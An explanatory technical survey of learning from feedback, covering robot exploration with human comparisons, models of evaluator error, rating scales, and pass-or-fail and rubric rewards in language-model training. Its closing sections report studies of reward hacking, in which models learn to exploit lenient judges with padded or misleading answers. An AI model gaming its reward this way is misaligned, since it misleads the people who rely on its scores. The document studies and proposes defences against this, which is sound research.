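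The experiments also varied how fine the judgements were. In a four-room maze, the program answered only if the two states' distances to the goal differed by at least a set amount. When that amount was roughly one room, HuGE still learned, but clearly more slowly than with finer answers. Adding errors to the answers also slowed it down but did not stop it from finding the goal. Fine preferences are therefore not harmful in themselves. HuGE uses them to direct exploration, whereas in the 2011 rule each improvement also increases the reward for novelty.

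HuGE also worked with human evaluators. In the kitchen task, 109 volunteers without special training gave 2,678 comparisons, and the robot learned faster from these than from the program's answers. Starting from five demonstrations for each task, a physical robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons and to draw the letter U with 150.

HuGE assumes that somebody returns the robot to its starting position after each attempt. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, found that without these resets, HuGE often chose places the robot could not reach, and the robot became trapped. Their method estimates which places the robot can reach from its current position and chooses only among those. It outperformed HuGE in simulation without resets. On physical robots, it learned to cross a living room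 with 453 comparisons over eight hours and to push a bowl with 200 comparisons over one hour, starting each task from about ten demonstrations.

People can also give the robot more specific directions. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) used corrections such as "more to the left" to guide exploration, and needed less practice on two tasks with sparse rewards. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people collected helpful examples during training, and the robot reached 100% success on four physical tasks. It achieved the same rate, and learned faster, by replaying demonstrations recorded beforehand. Liu et al. (2026) point out in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that constant supervision limits training because people get tired, respond slowly and are expensive. HuGE avoids much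 of this problem because it requires only occasional comparisons.

Separating guidance from learning has its own limits. HuGE requires a goal the robot can recognise and counts a run as successful if the robot ends there, so it would not teach a robot to approach gracefully, however consistently people preferred graceful runs. The robot also stops travelling and starts exploring once it reaches the chosen state, runs out of time or makes no progress. Torne and colleagues added this rule because too many repeated steps in one state can teach the policy to get stuck there. For a robot that should stay docked, the rule might remove the examples it needs to learn to stay in place.

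### Settling too early

A learner that explores too little can fail just as badly. Torne and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of nine rooms, where a robot starts in the middle room and the goal is in the room above. With relabelling alone, the robot kept practising routes to places it already knew, drove into a wall and never found the goal. When it sought out rarely visited places, it found the goal, but only after exploring both sides of the maze. With comparisons to guide it, the robot reached the goal much sooner.

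Maximising a learned reward can cause the same failure. When Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to the comparisons, the estimated distances had three low points, only one at the goal. A learner that only moved towards lower estimates could settle at one of the other two. HuGE kept visiting all three and learned to reach each one.

The dock behind the wall is a harder case. The comparisons lead to RRR, where each correction on its own looks worse. If the exploration weight has fallen almost to zero by then, the robot stays at RRR. A rule that stops after several failures would also end the search there. An evaluator who stops only when she would accept the run avoids this mistake, since RRR never docks. But if she accepts any run that reaches the target, the robot may stop searching before it has learned to stay there.

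## Errors and ties in fine judgements

The ten comparisons that led the robot through the junctions worked only because the evaluator never made a mistake. If each answer were right 90% of the time, the probability of getting all ten turns right would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Asking about each junction seven times and going with the majority would raise this to about 97%, but would take 70 comparisons.

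Comparisons are weakest at the beginning and end of learning. As Akrour and colleagues explain in *Programming by Feedback*, a learner's first behaviours have so little to do with the task that the evaluator can easily see them all as equally irrelevant. Near the end, the behaviours are all good and differ so little that she can easily misrank two of them. In both phases she sees little benefit from her effort. This may make her answers less consistent, which makes the learner's next attempts worse.

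### How often a comparison goes wrong

Akrour and colleagues use a simple model of these mistakes. Let z be the difference in utility between two runs according to the evaluator's true preferences, and let d be a threshold. If z is larger than d, she always picks the better run. If z is smaller, she picks the better run with probability

(d + z) / (2d).

Her probability of being right is 1/2 when the two runs are equally good, and it rises linearly to 1 as z approaches d. With d = 0.5, she is right with probability 0.9 when the runs differ by 0.4 and 0.6 when they differ by 0.1.

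The learner could repeat a comparison n times and go with the majority. Suppose the answers are independent and each is right with probability p. The majority can be wrong only if the share of right answers falls below its expected value by at least p − 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that the probability of this is at most

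exp(−2n·(p − 1/2)²).

For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 20 / (2·(p − 1/2)²), or about 1.5/(p − 1/2)². If p = 0.9, the minimum is 9.4, so ten repeats are enough. If p = 0.6, it is 149.8, so the evaluator would have to answer 150 times.

| Difference in utility | Chance of a right answer | Information per answer | Repeats for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
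| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.12 bits | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.03 bits | 150 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.007 bits | 600 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of repeats. At a difference of 0.05, an answer gives less information than the first good-or-bad label at the ten junctions, which gave 0.011 bits.

Hoeffding's inequality gives more repeats than are needed. An exact calculation gives three for p = 0.9 and about 65 for p = 0.6. Even 65 answers about a single pair could use up most of an evaluator's patience. Her answers are also unlikely to be independent, because if she overlooks something in a run once, she may overlook it again.

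The more common Bradley-Terry model has no threshold. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) gives each option a score and sets the probability of preferring one option to another at 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the difference between their scores. Setting x = 4z makes this curve as steep at z = 0 as the threshold model with d = 0.5. Both models then give a probability of about 0.60 at z = 0.1. At z = 0.4, Bradley-Terry gives 0.83 and the threshold model gives 0.90. At z = 1, Bradley-Terry still predicts mistakes in about 2% of answers, while the threshold model predicts none. Bradley-Terry can therefore account for an occasional careless answer about an obvious case. Akrour and colleagues preferred the threshold because it is in the same units as utility, which makes it easy to interpret and set.

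Experiments with people show the same general pattern. *S-EPOA* (2024) reports that people who compared video clips of simulated robots agreed with the true ranking less often as the difference in reward shrank. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of language-model answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better" (74%), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%). The researchers left out the "slightly better" cases when they tested their models.

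The strength of a person's preference is a less reliable guide to whether someone else would agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a large set of answer pairs, each judged by several people. Strong judgements correctly predicted another person's preference only 3.65 percentage points more often than weak ones did.

### A learner that underestimates the evaluator

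The learner doesn't know d. Akrour and colleagues let it assume that d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a limit M, and may change from one answer to the next. For differences no larger than M, the average probability that the evaluator picks the better run is then

1/2 + (z/2M)·(1 + ln(M/z)).

A high M means the learner expects many mistakes. Suppose the preferred run is better by 0.1 under one set of weights and worse by 0.1 under another. With M = 0.25, the evaluator's answer favours the first set by about 7.6 to 1. With M = 1, the ratio is only 2 to 1, so the learner needs more answers to reach the same conclusion.

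The researchers tested the effect on a simulated grid with 25 states, where the learner could move in four directions or stay still, and each move failed half the time. A program played the evaluator and made mistakes according to the model. The program's limit was 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the learner assumed a limit that was equal or higher. They averaged the results over 21 runs for each combination of limits.

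Performance depended mainly on the evaluator's actual competence, and less on what the learner assumed it to be. But however competent the evaluator was, it made more mistakes when the learner underestimated it. Akrour and colleagues had not expected this, since the evaluator itself had not changed. They explain that a learner with less trust in the answers learns more slowly, so it keeps showing poor behaviours, which are harder to compare. The evaluator then makes more mistakes, which slows the learner further. The first few comparisons matter most, because the behaviours are worst then.

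The learner reached the target behaviour after about 30 judgements, which the researchers considered slow for 25 states. They blamed the way it described each run, which recorded the time spent in each state but not which states were next to each other. When the learner found that one state was valuable, it therefore learned nothing about the neighbouring states.

The learner in the study never assumed a lower limit than the evaluator's real one, so the study doesn't show that more trust is always better. Under the formula, a learner that assumes M = 0.25 gives zero probability to any weights under which the evaluator has made a mistake over a difference larger than 0.25. If she does make such a mistake, the learner permanently rules out the correct weights.

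### Choosing questions the evaluator can answer

A learner that looks for informative questions may choose ones the evaluator can't answer reliably. *S-EPOA* warns that this kind of selection can make the problem of indistinguishable clips particularly severe. For example, the earlier comparison of runs C and D tested whether v, the weight of "lights halfway", was above or below 0.5, and it gave a full bit of information when the evaluator made no mistakes. But the two runs never differ by more than 0.2 in utility, so with d = 0.5 she is right only 60% of the time on average, and her answer gives about 0.04 bits.

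The robot could ask about the same weight using runs that differ more. Run B spends all its time with the lights halfway, so its utility is v. A run that spends half its time with nothing in view and half close to the lights has a utility of 0.5. Her preference between these two also indicates whether v is above or below 0.5, but their utilities can differ by as much as 0.5. She is right 75% of the time on average, and her answer gives about 0.28 bits, seven times as much as before. However, both runs are usually worse than C, so this comparison teaches the robot about her preferences without showing her a better run.

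Letting people explore groups of behaviours, rather than showing them pairs, may also reduce errors. In a small user study, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that experts made mistakes in 10.8% of their preferences with groups and 12.8% with pairs.

### What "equal" can mean

If an evaluator can call two runs equal, as in the docking experiment, she doesn't have to guess when she can't tell them apart. The robot can also learn more from this answer than from a preference. Suppose she notices any difference above 0.05 and makes no mistakes. If she calls C and D equal, v must be between 0.375 and 0.625. This rules out three-quarters of the range and gives the robot two bits, compared with one bit from a forced choice.

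*B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for preference-based learning, records an "equal" answer as half a preference for each behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this pushes the two estimated utilities together. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead extends the model so that a tie is a separate outcome with its own probability. The experiments support using ties, but they used no real human data that included them.

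Simulated evaluators need a rule for when two behaviours count as equal. One evaluator in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) labels two behaviours equal when their rewards differ by less than 0.5% of the learner's recent average. This margin grows as the learner improves, so the evaluator ignores larger differences near the end of training than at the start. Like the tolerance in the maze experiment, such a margin can also limit over-exploration.

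An answer of "equal" is much less useful when the evaluator means "both hopeless". If she gives it for every pair of failures, the learner has nothing to guide its search until it finds the acceptable behaviour, just as with good-or-bad labels. The learner also shouldn't conclude that the two runs have the same utility, since she may not have looked for a difference. *B-Pref* includes a simulated evaluator that skips a pair when both behaviours score below a set level. Skipping avoids that mistake, but it also discards the comparisons between failures that could have guided the early search.

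A tie may also reflect the task more than the behaviours. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 votes by people comparing answers from two language models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by about 1% to 3% on average. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions, but had little connection with how close the models' ratings were. Similarly, if a robot starts right in front of its dock, two very different policies may both succeed, and a tie would then be little evidence of how they compare from farther away.

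### How many grades a scale should have

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes training a simulated running robot on ratings of short video clips, using scales with two to eight grades. The robot learned better with three to seven grades than with two or eight. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to give each grade a clear meaning when there are too many. But one of the researchers gave all the ratings, and there were only three training runs per scale. In simulations with error-free ratings, more grades helped on one task and hurt on another, possibly because the boundaries between grades were badly placed.

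Research on other kinds of ratings also suggests a moderate number of grades. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, analysed an earlier dataset and estimated that a rating carries 0.42 bits of useful information on a two-point scale, 0.83 on a six-point scale and 0.81 on a ten-point scale. *Rating*, a study of how hard people find rating, cites an experiment with scales of 2 to 101 points, in which people were happiest and most consistent with 5 to 10 points. Together with White's results, these findings suggest five to seven grades, though only White and colleagues tested robot behaviour.

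The benefit of extra grades also depends on how the learner uses them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives. Everyone answered on an 11-point scale, and the researchers merged the answers into five-point and two-point versions. They then used either averaging or a neural network to predict, from some people's answers, how a separate group of 19 would respond.

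With two grades, the network needed about 17 people to match the average of 18 people's answers. With five grades it needed 44% fewer people than averaging, and with eleven grades 54% fewer. Averaging estimates the share of people on each side of every cut-off, so it uses only which side each answer falls on. The network can also use how far an answer is from the cut-off, and can learn that one person tends to be harsher than the rest. These figures leave out the extra answers needed to train the network. Because nobody answered on the shorter scales, the study doesn't show whether people would have been quicker or more consistent with fewer grades.

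A scale's range is a separate choice from its number of grades. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on each. The students' average scores were highly reliable on all three.

The grades also have to distinguish between the runs the robot produces, which are mostly failures at first and mostly successes later. An evaluator who compares each run with the best so far doesn't have this problem, because her standard rises as the robot improves.

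### The case for coarse labels

White and colleagues had 20 people train simulated robots for 30 minutes with good-or-bad labels and 30 minutes with comparisons. They gave about 14 labels a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a label, mainly because the clips in a pair were often very similar. People found labels less demanding, and the robots learned about as well from labels as from comparisons, or better. Comparisons were slower partly because each one involved two new clips. Comparing each run with the best so far would save some of that time.

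*How many bits per rating* proposes counting bits per second to weigh the speed of ratings against their content. At the speeds in White's study, comparisons could convey at most 8.7 bits a minute. Labels could convey 14 if half the clips were good, but only about 1.1 if 1 in 100 were. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, labels convey more per minute than comparisons when between about 15% and 85% of the clips are good. If she gets 10% of the comparisons wrong but still labels perfectly, the lower limit falls to about 6%. Labels can therefore be the better choice for a learner that already succeeds fairly often, but not for one that almost always fails.

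People also often agree more on coarse labels than on fine comparisons. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests the emotional intelligence of language models, three people agreed on 75% of two-way judgements but only 58% of comparisons. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) uses a "reasonable" or "unreasonable" label, chosen after a pilot study. The researchers concluded that if people think of reasonableness as yes-or-no, making them compare two reasonable replies adds noise.

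Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common. If two people each call 95% of runs "bad" at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *AttuneBench*, kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51 for the two-way judgements and between −0.02 and 0.23 for comparisons, so coarse labels kept their advantage after this correction. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), merging a five-level scale into two levels raised kappa from between 0.42 and 0.54 to between 0.68 and 0.76.

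Merging grades can raise agreement by hiding differences. Two people who rate a run 4 and 5 on a five-level scale disagree, but they agree if both grades count as "good", although the merged label gives less information about the run. People may also disagree because they want different things, not because one of them made a mistake. When only one person evaluates a robot, it mainly matters that her own ratings are consistent.

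Some studies find better agreement on finer judgements. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), two researchers read 1,909 sentences and reached a kappa of 0.62 on whether each contained praise and 0.75 on how strong the praise was. The second figure includes partial credit for near misses, so the two are not directly comparable. *CQA-Eval* (2025) had experts check medical answers either as a whole, which took about four minutes each, or sentence by sentence, which took almost eight. Kappa for correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences. When experts checked only three sentences per answer, agreement stayed at the higher level and the work took about as long as judging the whole answer. Judging a short part of a robot's run might bring a similar benefit.

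*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of comparisons against ratings. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and comparing pairs. Agreement between the experts was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings, where 1 means that everyone ranks the paintings identically. The experts made 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of each. Ratings were still needed to show how good the paintings were in absolute terms, so the researchers used comparisons to order the paintings and the most consistent ratings to set the scale.

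Schmidt and colleagues achieve something similar with yes-or-no questions. They had a language model rank documents by how well each answered a search query, and check each one against five increasingly strict criteria, from "on the right topic" to "treats the topic in depth". The answers put rankings from different queries on one scale. This raised the correlation between each query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80.

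An evaluator could judge the docking robot in the same way, by asking whether it kept the lights in view, got halfway, reached the right distance, faced the right way and stayed there. Each question needs only a yes or a no. If each step requires the earlier ones, the five answers sort runs into six grades, including four for runs that never dock.

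## Pass-or-fail rewards in language-model training

When a language model learns to solve mathematics problems, a program usually replaces the evaluator. It compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model is the policy, which chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the behaviour is the whole written solution. The program applies the same standard every time, but it still gives only a good-or-bad label, so a solution with one slip in its last line gets the same 0 as a page of nonsense.

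### Scoring each answer against its group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for training language models with pass-or-fail rewards. *DAPO* (2025) sets out the calculation and describes a training system that ByteDance and university researchers built on GRPO.

1. The model writes G answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. The checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
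3. The training program works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. This is the answer's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A limit on each update stops the probabilities from changing too much at once.

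A right answer has a large effect when right answers are rare. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and one answer in 16 is right, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the right answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. If eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1.

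If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. GRPO compares answers only by their labels, so it always scores two wrong answers equally.

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group contains no success is

(1 − p)ᴳ.

With p = 0.001 and 16 answers, this is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%. The chance that all the answers are right is pᴳ, and only the remaining groups teach the model anything:

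| Success rate | All 16 wrong | All 16 right | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | almost 0 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | almost 0 | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | almost 0 | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.99 | almost 0 | 85.1% | 14.9% |

At a success rate of 0.001, the model needs about 63 groups on average, or about 1,000 answers, to produce a success. This matches the earlier formula of 1/p tries. Training on other questions may raise the success rate in the meantime, so the model may still succeed on a question after a group in which every answer failed.

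### Questions a model never solves

Groups in which every attempt fails are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that a model with four billion parameters failed all 32 attempts on more than half of about 17,000 mathematics problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems, or about 15%.

Whether a model "never" solves a problem depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, so it could probably solve some of those 823 problems with more attempts. Qu and colleagues were stricter, choosing only hard problems that the model failed 128 times in a row. A model with a true success rate above 2.3% would do that less than 5% of the time.

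Some problems seem to remain out of a model's reach even after training. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) tested a model on 156 digital circuit design problems before and after reinforcement learning. Problems with an initial success rate below 20% improved the most on average, but the model never solved ten of the 156. The group that improved the most included both problems the model sometimes solved and problems it never solved, and only the ones it sometimes solved could give it a direct signal.

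### Discarding groups or answering more often

The system in *DAPO* discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. It keeps drawing new questions until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. If 40% of groups were mixed, filling a batch of 512 would take 1,280 questions.

This filter raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, from 42 to 50 out of 100. The model trained with plain GRPO had scored 30. The researchers added their techniques one at a time, with the filter last, so the eight-point gain doesn't show how much the filter would help on its own. They also report that training reached the same performance sooner with the filter, even though it discards some answers.

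*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found the filter less successful. It held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75, and it substantially increased computation. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a question and leave only inferior ones. That explanation doesn't fit the rule in *DAPO*, which removes whole groups with identical results and leaves mixed groups intact.

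A more basic limitation is that discarding an all-fail group saves effort but doesn't help the model solve the question. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that, with a fixed group size, the hardest questions are the most likely to be discarded. It instead samples more answers for harder questions. This works well at a success rate of 1%, where 69 answers give an even chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the same chance takes 693 answers, and at zero no number is enough. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard questions, but it also needs at least one correct answer.

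Qu and colleagues also tried to make the model explore more by adding a bonus for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. The model's choices became increasingly random, but it solved about the same share of hard problems as without the bonus. Rewarding the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts didn't help either, because this reward also provides no signal when every attempt fails.

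### Easier questions first

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the problem with a simple puzzle. The model received a list of the connections in a star-shaped network, in which ten branches of ten points each led out from the centre. It had to write down the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. A model that picked a branch at random and traced it without error would succeed one time in ten. The small model they used never succeeded, so it must have made mistakes in tracing the branches as well as in choosing them.

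Four training methods, including three designed to help when rewards are rare, left the success rate at zero. But when the researchers mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points, without changing the reward or the training algorithm, the model learned to solve both kinds.

Other easy puzzles didn't work, because an easier question has to exercise the skill that the hard one requires. With two branches of five points each, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With five branches of two points each, it could look up the answer directly, so it never learned to go back and try another branch. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

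Qu and colleagues found a similar limit with mathematics. They trained a model on 256 hard problems together with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. It improved quickly at first, but ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. In a smaller test that paired one hard problem with one easy one, learning sped up slightly when the two were closely related and slowed considerably when they were unrelated. They attribute this to interference, in which training mostly improves what already earns a reward and can hold back progress on other problems.

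The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Prakash and Buvanesh could adjust the difficulty of a single skill, but easier mathematics problems may require different skills from harder ones. Results in programming fall between the two. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that chains of increasingly hard questions brought modest gains when training moved strictly from easy to hard, and less consistent gains otherwise.

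Another approach is to make the hard question easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times and changed the form of answer they required, which raised the model's accuracy. Training directly on the original problems had brought little or no improvement. If a question offered four possible answers, random guessing would leave only 1% of groups of 16 attempts without a success. But the checker would reward lucky guesses along with sound reasoning, so the signal would be more frequent and less reliable.

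*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) gave a model a simpler subproblem alongside each of 98 mathematics problems it had never solved. The model then solved 78 of them at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. These figures measure its performance with the subproblems provided, before any training on the results.

### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues had more success with hints. They took a human-written solution to each hard problem and found the shortest opening from which the model could reach the right answer at least once. Where no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings.

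The opening of the human text put the model in a position from which it sometimes succeeded, much like placing the robot at the last junction of the right route. The model never practised copying the text. What it learned also helped when it had no hint. The researchers suggest this is because the model often goes back over earlier steps while it reasons, so it also practises from positions closer to the start.

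They tested this by telling the model not to restate or revisit anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

With the original instruction, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems than with standard training, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right. On recent competition problems, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 48% before any of this training to 58%, though part of that gain might have come from ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs a worked solution for every hard problem, so it can't help with a problem nobody has solved.

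### Scoring the steps

When a model's final answers are always wrong, whether scoring intermediate steps helps depends on where the scores come from. One method tested by Prakash and Buvanesh has the model finish the same partial solution many times, before and after a step, and scores the step by the change in success rate. If two in ten continuations succeed before the step and five in ten succeed after it, the step earns 0.3. Because these scores are computed from the same final pass-or-fail labels, a step earns zero if every continuation fails both before and after it.

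The researchers tried to get around this by having a more capable model write the continuations. One such model solved about 65% of the hard puzzles and gave non-zero scores to about half the steps. The learner still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think the two models were too different, so a step that helped the stronger one was of little use to the weaker one.

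*RewardFlow* (2026) combines all the attempts at a task into a map of the states they visited, then works backwards from the successful endings to score each step. Every step scores zero if no attempt succeeds. But when all the attempts succeed, the map can still separate useful steps from detours, which pass-or-fail labels do not distinguish.

Scores based on inspecting the steps don't have this weakness. *VeriGraph* (2026) trained a model to analyse data and record the evidence for its conclusions. At first, many attempts broke the required format and failed before their conclusions could be judged, so the researchers began with worked examples. They then found that scoring the intermediate steps and the inferences along with the final answer gave the strongest signal.

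An inspecting judge also has to be accurate. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* looks for the step where a failed mathematics solution goes wrong. To test the judge, the researchers had the model continue each solution from just before the flagged step and from just after it. Including the step lowered the success rate, and the drop was 45% larger than for steps flagged by a more conventional judge. The judge was therefore finding real mistakes. Even so, the model learned less on 1,758 hard problems when the judge replaced the answer key as the source of rewards. On the full set of problems, which were easier on average, the two rewards worked equally well.

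### Rubrics

Many questions have no single correct answer for a program to check. A rubric lets a judge grade answers to these questions against a list of smaller requirements. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. Another model then judged which criteria each new answer met.

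In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

The rubric gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, the total weight is 2.9. An answer that meets only the optional criterion earns 0.3/2.9, or 0.10, and one that also meets the essential criterion earns 1.3/2.9, or 0.45. A doctor might find both answers unacceptable, but training with GRPO can now favour the second. A pass-or-fail reward is a rubric with a single criterion.

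A second version shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall. Compared with a judge that gave ratings without a rubric, it produced relative score gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

The reference answers accounted for part of the improvement. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, ratings without a rubric led to a score of 23.9%. Rubrics written without reference answers led to 32.0%, and rubrics written with them led to 35.9%. Comparing each answer with a reference, without a rubric, led to 31.7%. Using one generic rubric for every question also did worse than using rubrics tailored to each question.

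The main comparisons all set one kind of graded score against another, so they don't measure how much a graded reward adds to a pass-or-fail one. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work closer to that question, in which combining checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone.

### Raising the score without improving the answer

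*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, compares a pass-or-fail reward to a cliff and a continuous one to a ramp, and recommends continuous rewards wherever possible. But it warns that a model can exploit a reward from a learned judge, which researchers call reward hacking. This is the main objection to graded scores. For example, an answer that opens with a neat bulleted summary may meet the criterion "well organised" whatever follows, and a model can learn to open every answer that way.

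In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge wrongly gives credit during training. They trained a model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge or a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

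With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When the judges gave wrong credit, they typically accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the right one.

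A better judge reduced these errors but couldn't correct a bad rubric. In medicine, when the three models followed the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

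The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something undesirable. A model could therefore score higher by writing longer answers with more claims, including false ones. The researchers note that this is a correlation and that they ran each configuration only once. Language models also gave the final verdict, and they may share some of the training judge's faults.

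In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern over time. They trained models with a weaker judge and tested them every 20 steps with a stronger one. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. If the weaker judge had been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

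Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the reward. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. Late in training, this raised the largest model's average score from the stronger judge by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline, but the science score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

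Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than the remedy did. The largest model reached 67.5% in science without the remedy, whereas its late average with the remedy was at most 57.4%. But finding the peak requires regular checks by the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has probably stopped improving. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three models' own score.

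Researchers are also trying to catch the problem earlier. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

A stricter defence is to give a graded bonus only to answers that have already passed a check. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) does this with a bonus for correct answers that would change the model in much the same way as an expert's solution. A wrong answer can't get the bonus, however closely it resembles the expert's. But the bonus doesn't help on questions the model always fails, where it most needs a finer signal. If the reward instead gives partial credit for failures, the model may learn to get that credit and not improve further.

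This can happen even when a program assigns the grades. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs and proofs that they work, and gave partial credit for programs that compiled but whose proofs failed. The reward rose quickly in training, but the researchers say this doesn't establish that the model became better at writing verified programs. Counting the fully verified programs separately would show whether it had.

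### When good-or-bad labels are enough

Pass-or-fail rewards often work well. *DAPO* raised a model's AIME score from almost 0% to 50% using little more than right-or-wrong labels and a penalty for overlong answers. On the star puzzle with three branches of three points, Prakash and Buvanesh's model started with a success rate of about 20% and learned the task with all four of their methods, including plain training on final answers.

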